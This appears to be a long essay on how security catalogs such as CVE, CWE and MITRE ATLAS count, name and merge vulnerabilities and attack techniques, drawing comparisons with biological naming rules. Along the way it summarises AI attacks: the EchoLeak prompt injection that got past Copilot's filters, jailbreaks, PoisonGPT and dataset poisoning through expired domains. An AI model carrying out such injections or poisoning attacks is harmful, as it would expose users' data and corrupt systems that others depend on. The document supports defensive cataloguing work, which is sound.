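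The attack had to get past several defences, including a filter for injected prompts and restrictions on outgoing links and images. Microsoft assigned one identifier, which is reasonable because the gaps in these defences exposed data only in combination, though someone could argue for several identifiers because Microsoft could repair the gaps separately. The identifier belongs to Copilot and not to the language model inside it, as in the reading of the invented case that produces three identifiers.

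The August 2026 rules still leave much of this to each CNA's judgement. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Such decisions may become more common as leading AI companies use their models to find flaws in other people's software, possibly faster than the existing process can handle. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* for these companies requires them to check for duplicates and have people validate the findings before assigning identifiers.

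### What vendors accept as vulnerabilities

Suppliers usually decide first, so it matters which reports they accept. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the security flaw reporting policies of 264 companies drawn from lists of AI products by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly include or exclude some of the main types of flaw.

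| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a model making things up) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agreed most about flaws with familiar security effects and least about flaws in what the model writes. Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, and seven because they considered the behaviour expected. Five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and two said they could not patch the flaw. The last two reasons match the difficulties with retraining.

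The numbers are small, and many of the policies are for bug bounties, which pay people for reports. A vendor may decline to pay for a jailbreak and still try to prevent it. Even so, the policies suggest that the same report could count as a vulnerability at one vendor but not at another. Vendors also change their policies. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, and more than 57% of them concerned which products and flaws were eligible. A rise in recorded AI flaws may therefore mean only that vendors have started to accept them.

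Any count of AI flaws in CVE also depends on what the researcher includes. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) studied records from 2021 to 2025 and used a system of AI agents to separate flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on AI itself.

### Whether jailbreaks should have CVE identifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail against giving jailbreaks identifiers. NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It argues that the model computes its output as trained, and that because adversarial prompts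 work on models in general, an identifier would only restate a known class of attack.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training. The resulting backdoor is in a particular file of weights, so users can check whether they have that file.

Others object on practical grounds. In a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* criticises the US agency CISA for recommending something like CVE for flaws in AI models. StackAware expects the unpredictability of AI systems to add to the noise that CVE already creates.

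Supporters can argue that jailbreaks meet the definition of a vulnerability. If a developer publishes a list of things its model must refuse, a jailbreak arguably violates an explicit policy, though it's debatable whether that is a security policy. Keller argues that without common identifiers, findings are scattered across blogs and separate advisories, and fixes take longer. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for bringing new standards for AI vulnerabilities into CVE, though not specifically for jailbreaks.

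NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes unsafe input to a database, not in the database. But language models have no way to separate a user's text from commands as reliably as databases can. If no application can use a model securely, the CVE rules call for a single identifier covering all affected products, which suggests that the flaw is in the model. For prompt injection, NVIDIA can answer that the application should limit what the model can reach. That answer is weaker for jailbreaks, where the harm may be the text itself and the application may be little more than a chat window.

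Deciding what counts as one jailbreak is a bigger obstacle. A user can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so an identifier for each wording would be useless. An identifier for a general method would describe a class of attack, and ATLAS already has a code for jailbreaks, AML.T0054. The best candidates for CVE lie in between, such as a method that reliably defeats a specific safeguard in a named version of a model. The developer could confirm such a flaw and later record whether a new version still has it. Some vendors already look for flaws of roughly this kind. Piao and colleagues quote one bug bounty that focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests.

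### Levels of weakness in CWE

CWE's editors face the same question about kinds of flaw, and the catalog's levels help them answer it. A pillar is the broadest kind of entry, such as CWE-707, the failure to make input or output safe before passing it on. The class CWE-74, which covers injection in general, is under that pillar. SQL injection, CWE-89, is a base, which is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw. A variant is narrower and usually concerns one technology. For example, CWE-564 covers SQL injection through the Java tool Hibernate. MITRE advises people who label individual flaws to choose a base or variant where one fits, because a very broad label is usually correct but gives a developer little help.

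When an AI flaw appears, MITRE can extend an existing entry or add a new one, and it has done both. According to Cisco, MITRE added AI-related examples to its existing entries for SQL injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and code injection. In 2024 it created CWE-1426, which covers failure to check the output of generative AI, and CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection. In 2025 it added CWE-1434, which covers unsafe settings for running a generative model.

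MITRE defines CWE-1427 as a fault in how a product builds prompts from outside data, so that the model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. That wording favours treating each product in the invented case as separately at fault.

CWE entries can overlap. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a chatbot write a malicious database command, which the application runs. The flaw involves CWE-1427 because of how the instruction got in, CWE-1426 because the application didn't check the output, and CWE-89 because of the effect on the database. A CNA may list several weaknesses in one CVE record, so the overlap needn't produce extra CVE identifiers. But if one CNA lists all three for such a flaw and another lists only CWE-89 for a similar one, a search for prompt injection will miss the second record.

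People also apply the new code more widely than its definition suggests. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer security incident response centre, keeps a copy of CWE-1427 that links to 29 vulnerabilities citing the code. One of them is the disclosure of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. OWASP gave that problem its own entry in 2025, separate from prompt injection.

### What AVID and the AI Incident Database count

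AVID separates vulnerabilities from reports, and one vulnerability can have several reports. AVID's editors could enter the invented injection as one vulnerability with a report for each product. That would record both the common cause and the three occurrences, so no one would have to choose between one identifier and three. People rarely use this feature, though. Krawczyk and colleagues counted so few reports on the public site that at least 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities must have none, if each report belongs to one vulnerability.

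In the AI Incident Database, "report" instead means a news article or other document about an event. An incident is the alleged harm or near-harm itself, and it keeps one number however many reports describe it. In March 2026 the database had about four reports per incident. If the harm has not happened but could, the editors call it an issue. They can also record a similar event involving the same system as a variant of an existing incident.

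Recording cases as variants keeps the list short but makes it less useful for measuring frequency. If a company's chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to fifty people, the editors might record one incident and forty-nine variants, and someone counting only incident numbers would find one. Counting reports would be no better, because a single error that harms a celebrity could attract more articles than all fifty cases.

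## How biological names survive reclassification

Biologists also disagree about how many kinds of organism there are, and they have dealt with the consequences for much longer. The starting date for most plant names is 1753, when the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published *Species Plantarum*. Botanists have since merged, split and moved many of his groups, but they can still usually work out which plant he meant by a name. They can do this without agreeing on a classification because their rules control how a name attaches to organisms and leave each botanist free to sort them differently.

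Zoologists, botanists and bacteriologists have separate rulebooks for names. The *International Code of Zoological Nomenclature*, published by the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN), is meant to keep animal names stable and universal, and none of its provisions "restricts the freedom of taxonomic thought or actions". The International Association for Plant Taxonomy (IAPT) publishes the *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants*, which botanists amend at a congress about every six years. The current edition, the Madrid Code, came out in July 2025. A scientific name such as *Homo sapiens* identifies a species, as AML.T0051 identifies an attack technique in ATLAS.

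### Names attach to specimens

A botanist who names a new species must designate a type, usually one dried specimen in a herbarium (a collection of preserved plants). The name belongs permanently to that specimen and applies to whatever species the specimen turns out to be part of. The published description helps other people recognise the species, but a later botanist can rewrite it completely without affecting the name. The type does not have to be a typical member of its species. The type of a genus, the rank above species, is one of its species, so the genus name depends on that species' specimen. The type of a family is likewise one of its genera.

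Attack catalogs have nothing similar, and only an editable definition holds a code such as AML.T0051 in place.

Because so much depends on type specimens, botanists require them to be permanently preserved. A type cannot be a living organism, although a deep-frozen culture of algae or fungi is acceptable. In 2005 a group of botanists published a name for an orchid with a plant growing in a university nursery in the Philippines as its type. The name was never validly published because a living plant does not count as a type.

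If a type is lost, a botanist chooses a replacement from the material that the original author worked with. If none of that survives, any suitable specimen can serve as the replacement, called a neotype. If one sheet turns out to hold two species, the name stays with the part that best fits the original description. A type can also lack the features that botanists now need. Linnaeus's glasswort, *Salicornia europaea*, belongs to a group of plants that are easiest to tell apart by their genes, and its type specimen lacks the necessary features. In 2012 botanists designated a genetically tested plant from the Swedish island of Gotland to support the type.

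### A merge and a split

The beetles and authors in this example are invented. In 1850 Schmidt described black beetles from a lowland forest as *Aus niger* and put the type specimen in a Berlin museum. In 1900 Jones described red beetles from the nearby hills as *Aus ruber* and put the type specimen in London. In 1980 Lee compared hundreds of both kinds, along with some beetles from an offshore island, and concluded that they were all one variable species.

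Lee finds that the types of both *Aus niger* and *Aus ruber* fall within the merged species, so she has to use the older name, *Aus niger*, under the principle of priority set out in ICZN's *Article 23. Principle of Priority*. Many of the beetles are red and *niger* means black, but an author may not reject a name for being inappropriate. Lee lists *Aus ruber* as a synonym under *Aus niger*, and Jones's specimen stays in London. Anyone who finds *Aus ruber* in a paper from 1930 can look it up in the list of synonyms and find the current name.

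In 2020 Okafor studies the beetles' DNA and concludes that the lowland, hill and island beetles are three species. She also samples the two old type specimens. The Berlin specimen matches the lowland beetles, so they keep the name *Aus niger*. The London specimen matches the hill beetles, so *Aus ruber* comes back into use and keeps its date of 1900. No type comes from the island, so Okafor publishes a new name, *Aus insularis*, and designates a type for it. If the Berlin specimen had matched the island beetles, those would have been *Aus niger*, and the lowland beetles would have needed the new name, however common they were.

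*Aus ruber* can return only because nobody deleted the name or gave it to another beetle. The ICZN notes that a validly published name is never permanently retired, because a later split may need it, and that an older name gives access to past information about the group.

Priority can't decide between two names with the same publication date, so the first author to merge the groups chooses one, and everyone who merges them later must use it. Linnaeus published the tea genus, *Thea*, in May 1753 and *Camellia* that August, but botanists treat the two volumes of *Species Plantarum* in which they appeared as published on the same day. Robert Sweet first united the genera in 1818 and kept the name *Camellia*, so tea is now *Camellia sinensis*.

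Species names, like ATT&CK's dotted codes, include the parent category, so moving a species to another genus changes its name. When botanists moved *Antirrhinum spurium* from the snapdragons to the toadflaxes, it became *Linaria spuria*. The type specimen stayed the same and the second word changed only its ending, but a search for the old name would miss the new one. PowerShell had the same problem when MITRE moved it under another technique and its code changed.

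### Exceptions for names in wide use

Under strict priority, an older name found in one forgotten book could replace a name that thousands of people use. Zoologists therefore have to keep the younger name when two conditions hold. Nobody has used the older name as valid since 1899, and at least 10 authors have used the younger one in at least 25 works over the past 50 years, with at least 10 years between the earliest and the latest. If a younger name doesn't meet these conditions but an author thinks it deserves protection, the author can ask the ICZN for a ruling. Until it decides, everyone keeps using the younger name.

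Botanists protect a name by conserving it, which means listing it as the correct name despite older competing names. They can also conserve a name with a different type. Linnaeus named the grass *Bromus sterilis* in 1753, but its conserved type is a specimen from 1932. Botanists are not allowed to delete entries from the list. The entry for the mould genus *Alternaria* remains, although a rule change in 1981 made it unnecessary.

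Zoologists can also replace a type specimen. In *Opinion 2490 (Case 3770)* (2023), the ICZN set aside the old type specimens of two flies, *Bengalia jejuna* and *Bengalia torosa*, and designated new ones so that both names would keep their usual meaning. Such a ruling harms nobody when the groups are small and specialists agree on usage, but two much larger cases went less smoothly.

### The laboratory fruit fly

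The type species of *Drosophila* is *Drosophila funebris*, a distant relative of *Drosophila melanogaster*, the fruit fly that geneticists have studied for over a century. Genetic studies have shown that some flies in other genera also descend from the common ancestor of the *Drosophila* species, so the genus covers only part of its branch of the family tree. Many taxonomists want every genus to be a complete branch, which they could achieve by splitting *Drosophila*. The name would stay with *Drosophila funebris*, and the laboratory fly would become *Sophophora melanogaster*.

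In 2007 Kim van der Linde of Florida State University and six colleagues asked the ICZN to prevent this by making *melanogaster* the type species. The Commission refused by 23 votes to 4 and, unusually, published each member's reasons in *Opinion 2245 (Case 3407)* (2010). Frank Krell, who voted in favour, argued that the most frequently used animal name had to stay the same. László Papp, the only member who had worked on these flies, expected biologists to keep writing *Drosophila melanogaster* whatever the Commission decided, and promised to do so himself.

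Several opponents thought the change would cause more renaming than it prevented. Moving the type would have taken the name *Drosophila* away from the group of flies that includes *Drosophila funebris*, some of which are also laboratory species. Nina Bogutskaya suggested that more than a thousand species might have to change genus. Others objected that the applicants had not yet published the classification that made the request necessary. Doug Yanega was willing to use the Commission's powers to save a genus name or the second word of a species name, but not a particular combination of the two. Daphne Fautin pointed out that people could easily search for both names electronically.

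Fautin's argument is the most useful one for catalog editors because it uses the synonym list for the purpose that the applicants wanted the name to serve. But Fautin underestimates how reluctant people are to change a well-known name. *The genome sequence of a drosophilid fruit fly, Drosophila funebris (Fabricius, 1789)* describes the fault in the classification of *Drosophila* as well known and says that taxonomists cannot correct it without renaming *Drosophila melanogaster*, which would cause undesirable instability. This laboratory fly has kept its name because taxonomists have tolerated a classification that many of them consider wrong.

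### Acacia

*Acacia* was a huge genus of trees and shrubs with species in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Australia. Genetic studies showed that its species did not form a single evolutionary branch, so botanists would have to divide it into five genera. The type species, *Acacia scorpioides*, was African, so under the ordinary rules the Australian wattles, the largest of the five groups, would have lost the name.

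In 2003 the Australian botanists Tony Orchard and Bruce Maslin proposed conserving *Acacia* with an Australian type, *Acacia penninervis*. The Australian National Botanic Gardens explains that the name would then go to the largest fragment of the divided genus. In their 2005 paper *Acacia*, Luckow, Hughes and colleagues objected that the change would burden developing countries. They also cited guidelines under which priority should prevail if conserving a name for one part of the world would cause disadvantageous changes in another.

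Two committees recommended the proposal to give *Acacia* a new type, and the botanical congress in Vienna voted on it in 2005. Most of the votes were against it, but the congress treated the recommendation as approved because rejecting it took a majority of at least 60%. Moore (2011) called this a "minority rule" procedure and wanted the next congress to start from a version of the rulebook without the new type. According to *Acacia and the IBC* (2011), the opponents focused on how the vote was taken, not on the merits of the proposal. The congress in Melbourne in 2011 backed the Vienna procedure by a large majority, as Science in Public's *The Acacia debate* reports. Most of the African species are now in *Vachellia* and *Senegalia*.

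Robin and Carruthers (2012), in *National Identity and International Science*, describe the dispute as unusual because people fought it in the public media as well as among botanists. In 2024, botanists changed the voting rule so that a committee's recommendation needs a simple majority to pass.

Neither type could have kept the name *Acacia* stable for everyone, because the old type would have required Australians to relabel their wattles and the new one required Africans to relabel their thorn trees. The new type also gave the name a meaning that no priority rule would have produced. Under the old type, *Acacia* after the split would have covered the trees now in *Vachellia* and none of the species in *Acacia* today.

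### Clostridium difficile

In 1935 Ivan Hall and Elizabeth O'Toole isolated a bacterium from the stools of four infants and named it *Bacillus difficilis* because it was difficult to isolate. A few years later André Prévot moved it to the genus *Clostridium*. Under the name *Clostridium difficile* it became notorious as a cause of severe diarrhoea in hospital patients.

Lawson, Citron and colleagues moved the species again in *Reclassification of Clostridium difficile as Clostridioides difficile* (2016). They compared a gene that biologists often use to work out how bacteria are related, and found that even the species' closest relative was only 94.7% similar. Both species lay outside the group of bacteria to which taxonomists were restricting *Clostridium*. Experts resisted an earlier proposal to rename it *Peptoclostridium difficile*, according to Healio's *Clostridioides difficile* (2019).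 The new genus name, *Clostridioides*, is similar enough to the old one that doctors could keep writing *C. difficile*, as *Current and Ongoing Developments in Targeting Clostridioides difficile Infection and Recurrence* explains. The American institute that sets standards for clinical laboratories adopted the new name in early 2018, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had done so by March 2019.

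*Clostridium difficile* remained a valid name after both changes. Oren and Rupnik (2018), in *Clostridium difficile and Clostridioides difficile*, explain that both names are validly published and can be used. The naming rules cannot require a doctor to accept a new classification. This leaves scientists free to disagree, but researchers looking for outbreak reports have for years had to search for both names. The online database LPSN, which records bacterial names and their status, makes that easier by listing the names as synonyms. Its entry for the current name also gives the type strain, a culture that several collections hold under their own numbers, including ATCC 9689 and DSM 1296. A laboratory that is unsure what a name refers to can order this strain and compare it with its own sample.

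Bacteriologists have also renamed groups without reclassifying anything. In 2021 they brought the rank of phylum, a very broad grouping, under their rules and required every phylum name to come from a type genus. Proteobacteria became Pseudomonadota and Firmicutes became Bacillota. *On validly published names, correct names, and changes in the nomenclature* advises against using the older names, though many papers had used them. The change made names more consistent but the older literature harder to search.

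### What a name leaves open

A type determines which group gets a name but not how large the group is. Under the botanical rules, the type belongs to the name rather than the group, and the name does not fix the group's boundary. In the beetle example, Lee's *Aus niger* of 1980 covers all three populations and Okafor's of 2020 covers only one, yet both authors followed the rules. The table adds two more invented authors, Marsh and Grant, who drew other boundaries.

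| Author | Lowland beetles | Hill beetles | Island beetles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee 1980 | *Aus niger* | *Aus niger* | *Aus niger* |
| Marsh 1995 | *Aus niger* | *Aus ruber* | *Aus niger* |
| Grant 2005 | *Aus niger* | *Aus ruber* | *Aus ruber* |
| Okafor 2020 | *Aus niger* | *Aus ruber* | *Aus insularis* |

Suppose a museum database contains the entry "*Aus niger*, 12 beetles, 2008" without a location. The beetles could come from any of the three populations, depending on whose book the collector used. A list of synonyms does not help, because the name is correct in all four classifications. Franz and Sterner (2015), in *Taxonomy*, describe the general difficulty, which is that a name has to refer to a type, to somebody's theory of the group, and to a group of organisms in nature.

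In 1995 the botanist Walter Berendsohn proposed that databases record each name together with the publication whose definition of the group they follow. The museum would write "*Aus niger* sec. Lee 1980", where "sec." is short for the Latin *secundum*, "according to". "Towards a Language for Mapping Relationships among Taxonomic Concepts" (2009), by Nico Franz and Robert Peet, describes how to compare such entries using five relations from set theory.

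| Relation | Meaning | Example from the beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both cover exactly the same organisms | *Aus niger* according to Grant and according to Okafor |
| Includes | One covers everything in the other, and more | *Aus niger* according to Lee includes *Aus niger* according to Okafor |
| Included in | One lies entirely within the other | *Aus niger* according to Okafor is included in *Aus niger* according to Marsh |
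| Overlaps | They share some organisms, and each has others of its own | *Aus niger* according to Marsh and *Aus ruber* according to Grant |
| Disjoint | They share none | *Aus niger* and *Aus ruber*, both according to Okafor |

Exactly one of the five relations holds between any two groups that have members. The four authors recognise eight groups between them, which makes 28 pairs, but a specialist does not have to judge every pair because software can derive some relations from others. For example, if a specialist records that Lee's *Aus niger* includes Marsh's, and that Marsh's *Aus niger* overlaps Grant's *Aus ruber*, then Lee's species must share some beetles with Grant's and contain some that Grant's lacks. This rules out "same", "included in" and "disjoint". The relation is "includes" if Lee's species covers all of Grant's, and "overlaps" if it doesn't.

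The software therefore has to work with sets of possible relations. Five relations give 2⁵, or 32, such sets, including the empty set. If the software reaches the empty set, two of the specialists' judgements must contradict each other.

The method depends on information that people often fail to record. If the museum's collector did not note which book she used, nobody can reliably add it later unless the beetles survive. Attack catalogs have an advantage because a release number can take the place of the author's name. "AML.T0051 according to ATLAS 2026.07" is precise, and an analyst's software could add the release automatically. The year in LLM02:2026 serves the same purpose.

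### Reference cases for attack identifiers

An attack catalog could copy the biologists' method by giving each entry a reference case, a particular attack that the identifier stays attached to. For AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, MITRE could choose EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The record would have to include the hidden text, the model's version and settings, the instructions and tools the application gave it, the output, and the test for whether the attack succeeded.

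If MITRE later split the entry into injections through email and injections through web pages, the email entry would keep the code because it would contain EchoLeak, and the web page entry would get a new one. The editors would not have to argue about which half was more important, and people outside MITRE could predict the result. Readers would still need the release number, because an older alarm for a malicious web page would now have a code that covered only emails, just as older records of *Aus niger* may refer to beetles that are now *Aus ruber*. A reference case prevents an identifier from moving to an unrelated attack, but the identifier's meaning can still become narrower or wider.

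The comparison with biology is weakest on ancestry. A beetle has a place on the family tree whether or not anyone knows it, so Okafor could use DNA from a 170-year-old specimen to find out which population it belonged to. Attacks have no such tree, because although people copy and adapt some jailbreak prompts from others, two people can also invent the same trick independently. Whether an injection hidden in an image belongs with EchoLeak depends on whether the editors care most about how the text arrived, what the attacker wanted or which defence failed.

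However, types can work without a natural boundary. Thomas Pape, one of the commissioners who voted on *Drosophila*, called genera "subjective constructs of the human mind", yet a type still determines which genus keeps a name. Catalog editors only need to tell which side of a new boundary the reference case falls on. That can be difficult with attacks. EchoLeak, for example, was an injection, a data theft and an evasion of several filters. When a specimen is mixed, botanists keep the name on the part that fits the original description. Editors could similarly tie the code to a single step of the attack, such as when the model acts on the hidden text.

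A reference case stored as a repeatable test has a different weakness, since the test may stop working. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so no outsider can repeat it. A company may also withdraw the model that an attack was written for. The botanists' rule against living types fits well here, because a model that its owner keeps updating is like the orchid in the nursery, while a model whose weights anyone can download is like the frozen culture. An archive could store the weights with the software needed to run them, and researchers could examine the attack years later for features that nobody had thought to record.

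Even then, one failed run would prove little. If an injection succeeds 3% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes. She would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The reference case should therefore state the number of runs and the success rate as well as the prompt.

If the original system is gone and the attack can no longer be run, a transcript can still fix what the identifier refers to, just as an illustration can serve as the type for a plant name. But a transcript contains only what someone chose to save. If the editors later divided injections by how the model processed the hidden text, a transcript of the prompt and the answer might not show which group the case belonged to. The editors could then designate a new test to support the transcript, as botanists did for the glasswort, or replace the transcript with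 a similar attack on a current model. The botanical rules allow others to overturn a replacement if it proves to differ from the lost original, and the transcript would be the main evidence for such a challenge.

Botanists recommend keeping type specimens in public collections where researchers can examine them, but a public archive of working attacks, kept as reference cases, would also help attackers. An attack that the vendor has already fixed, such as EchoLeak, is safer to publish, but outsiders can no longer run it.

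## Merging duplicate and overlapping entries

Even with good counting rules, a catalog collects entries that its editors later want to merge. Some are true duplicates, created when two people registered the same thing separately. Software can replace one duplicate's code with the other's without changing what old records mean. Other entries describe different things that the editors decide to treat as one broader kind, and replacing their codes with the broader entry's code loses a distinction that the record's author made.

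Fast growth makes both kinds of merge more likely. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in ATLAS in September 2025. By July 2026, ATLAS had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI.

### The steps of a merge

An editor can check whether two entries are duplicates by looking for a case that belongs under one but not the other. Until July 2026, ATLAS had the entries AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets, and AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models*, a third-party copy of the second entry, includes PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false fact and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They published no dataset, so the case fits only AML.T0058. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*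 includes a case that fits only AML.T0019, in which researchers found that they could buy expired web domains that once hosted parts of large datasets and put poisoned data there. The two entries overlapped in purpose but weren't duplicates.

Next, the editors choose which code the merged entry will have. They leave a redirect at each retired code so that anyone who looks it up learns which code replaced it. Redirects can form chains. If X-19 redirects to X-07 and the editors later merge X-07 into X-50, software looking up X-19 must follow two redirects unless the editors point X-19 directly to X-50.

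Finally, the editors move the evidence, which includes case reports, defences and links to other catalogs, to the merged entry. Adding the old totals can count some cases twice. If a hospital filed 30 jailbreaks under X-07 and 20 under X-19, with 5 filed under both, the merged entry has 45 cases. This step is also a last check on the merge, because two entries with quite different defences may not be duplicates.

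### Which CVE number survives

Duplicates are common in CVE because hundreds of organisations assign its numbers. An earlier edition of the CVE Program's rules gave them four tests for choosing the survivor, to apply in order:

1. Keep the number that people cite most.
2. If the numbers are about equally common, keep the one from the most authoritative source. A supplier ranks above a coordinator, and a coordinator above a researcher.
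3. If the sources have equal authority, keep the number that has been public longest.
4. If the numbers became public at the same time, keep the one with the smallest numeric portion.

The organisation responsible for each discarded number marks its record as rejected and names the number it duplicates. CVE considers common use first, whereas biologists' rule of priority favours the oldest name, with an exception for names in wide use. The CVE order suits security better because a merge should leave as few people as possible with the wrong number. Only the last two CVE tests are easy to settle, because people can disagree about which number is more widely used, and the answer can change within days of a serious flaw becoming public.

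### The libwebp flaw

In September 2023, one flaw in libwebp, Google's open-source library for displaying WebP images, received at least two CVE numbers, and probably three. A malicious image could make the library write outside its allotted memory, which could let an attacker run code on the device.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attack that used malicious images to install the spyware Pegasus on an iPhone. On 7 September Apple fixed a flaw in its image-handling software and listed it as CVE-2023-41064. Four days later Google fixed a flaw in Chrome that Apple's security team and Citizen Lab had reported, and listed it as CVE-2023-4863. Apple's notice didn't mention the WebP image format, and Google's record described a problem in Chrome.

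Many other programs contain their own copy of libwebp, including desktop applications built with Electron, a toolkit that packages a web browser inside each program. A company that searched for affected software by product name would have found only Chrome. It could have updated every browser and closed the case with the same flaw still in its chat software.

On 25 September Google assigned a third number, CVE-2023-5129, to the library itself, with the maximum severity score of 10. Within days Google rejected that number as a duplicate of CVE-2023-4863 and extended the older record to name libwebp. This followed the first CVE test, since CVE-2023-4863 was by then the most cited number. But teams that had dismissed CVE-2023-4863 as a browser problem had to reopen it, and teams that had started work under CVE-2023-5129 had to relabel that work.

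Outside researchers who studied the fixes concluded that CVE-2023-41064 and CVE-2023-4863 were very probably the same flaw in libwebp. If so, they should have shared one number under the CVE programme's rule on shared code, but CVE-2023-41064 still has its own record. The US agency CISA lists both in its catalog of flaws that attackers have used, so anyone who counts entries there probably counts this flaw twice.

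For about two weeks, the main problem was that neither record named the library. A single record that described only Chrome would have misled the same companies. Merging the two records helped them only because Google corrected the description at the same time.

### Two ways to record a merge

The Gene Ontology, a catalog that biologists use to label what genes do, keeps the codes of merged entries as alternate identifiers. Its entry for the apoptotic process, a form of programmed cell death, has the code GO:0006915 and the alternate identifiers GO:0006917 and GO:0008632. A program that finds GO:0006917 in an old dataset can look it up in the current file and convert it to GO:0006915.

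The alternate identifier doesn't show whether the two entries were true duplicates. GO:0006917 used to mean the induction of apoptosis, or triggering the process, and GO:0008632 meant the apoptotic program. The current entry lists the first name as a related synonym and the second as a narrower one. A researcher who converts the codes and ignores the synonyms could conclude that a gene in an old study was labelled for the whole process, when the label referred only to the trigger.

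SNOMED CT, a catalog of clinical terms that hospitals use in patient records, uses different links to mark this difference. Its editors link a retired duplicate to the surviving entry with "same as", and they can link an entry retired as outdated or wrong to a successor with "replaced by". A hospital's software can follow a "same as" link without changing what a patient's record means, but a person may need to check the record after the software follows a "replaced by" link.

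Under SNOMED CT's system of links, CVE-2023-5129 would be marked as the same as CVE-2023-4863. The old ATLAS entry for poisoned models would need a weaker link, because its successor has a new definition.

### The ATLAS merge of July 2026

On 31 July 2026 MITRE created AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with three sub-techniques. They cover the same subjects as AML.T0019, AML.T0058 and AML.T0104 (poisoned tools that AI agents use). All three old codes are missing from that month's release. Vectra AI says MITRE retired the three techniques and consolidated them into AML.T0115.

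| Old entry | Closest new entry | Main change in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000, Datasets | adds file-sharing services and compromised data sources as ways to spread the data |
| AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001, Models | spells out that the tampering can affect a model's settings, structure and code as well as its weights |
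| AML.T0104, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools | adds hidden code and manipulated responses to the prompt injection in the old text |

The merge is sensible because the attacker does much the same thing in each case, and the sub-techniques keep the distinction between datasets, models and tools. Each old code also has one clear successor, so MITRE could have redirected all of them with three lines of data.

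The release file contains no such redirect. Its entry for AML.T0115 has a creation date, a definition and a maturity rating, but no field for earlier codes. The entry links to a tactic, its sub-techniques and defences, but not to AML.T0019, AML.T0058 or AML.T0104. MITRE keeps a changelog file beside the data, as the Ecosyste.ms listing shows, but a program that loads only the release file won't have it. By contrast, MITRE published version 20 of ATT&CK with both human-readable and machine-readable changelogs.

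Comparing technique counts or catalog modification dates would also miss the merge. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of the May release, counts 101 techniques, including Publish Poisoned Datasets. MITRE added two techniques in June, then removed three and added one in July, which brought the total back to 101. The catalog's overall modification date is 27 May in both releases, so a program that relied on that date would detect no change.

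The modification dates of individual entries are unreliable too. The entry for Domains, AML.T0008.002, describes how attackers buy expired web addresses and replace the data there. In the older copy of ATLAS that MISP distributes, it links to AML.T0019. In the July release it links to AML.T0115.000, so MITRE must have edited it after creating the new code, but its modification date is still 27 May. The entry for AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, AML.T0109, has the same date and also links to AML.T0115. Software that downloads only entries with a new date would keep the old versions of both.

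MITRE therefore repaired links inside ATLAS, but its process for links isn't fully reliable. In the same release, the entry for stolen web session cookies, AML.T0091.001, refers readers to Steal Web Session Cookie at AML.T0103. The correct code is AML.T0113, and AML.T0103 belongs to Deploy AI Agent. A check for missing codes would not catch this error, because AML.T0103 exists.

### What happened to the evidence

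In PromptRiskDB's copy from May 2026, the old entry AML.T0019 had three defences: verifying AI files, keeping a list of an AI system's components, and recording where datasets came from. The other old entry, AML.T0058, had only the list of components. In July, MITRE linked none of these to AML.T0115 or its sub-techniques. The new entry has three different defences: cleaning training data, testing models and scanning for vulnerabilities.

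This may well be an improvement, since MITRE wrote the new defences for sites that host datasets, models and tools, and these sites can inspect a file before listing it. The old defences helped people who download the files, and MITRE still links them to entries for supply-chain attacks, such as AML.T0010.002 for data. But a bank that follows AML.T0019 to its successor to protect its own systems will find defences meant for hosting sites. A good redirect would point to both the successor and the supply-chain entries.

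A redirect also has to point to the right level. MITRE rates each technique by the evidence that attackers can use it. "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown the attack in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" means that attackers have used it in practice. MITRE (2026) added a filter to help users prioritize threats by this rating. AML.T0019 was Demonstrated, and so is its closest successor, AML.T0115.000. The parent, AML.T0115, is Realized because attackers have published poisoned models and tools. If a company converted its old dataset findings to the parent code, they would move from Demonstrated to Realized without any new attack on a dataset.

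### Following an old code

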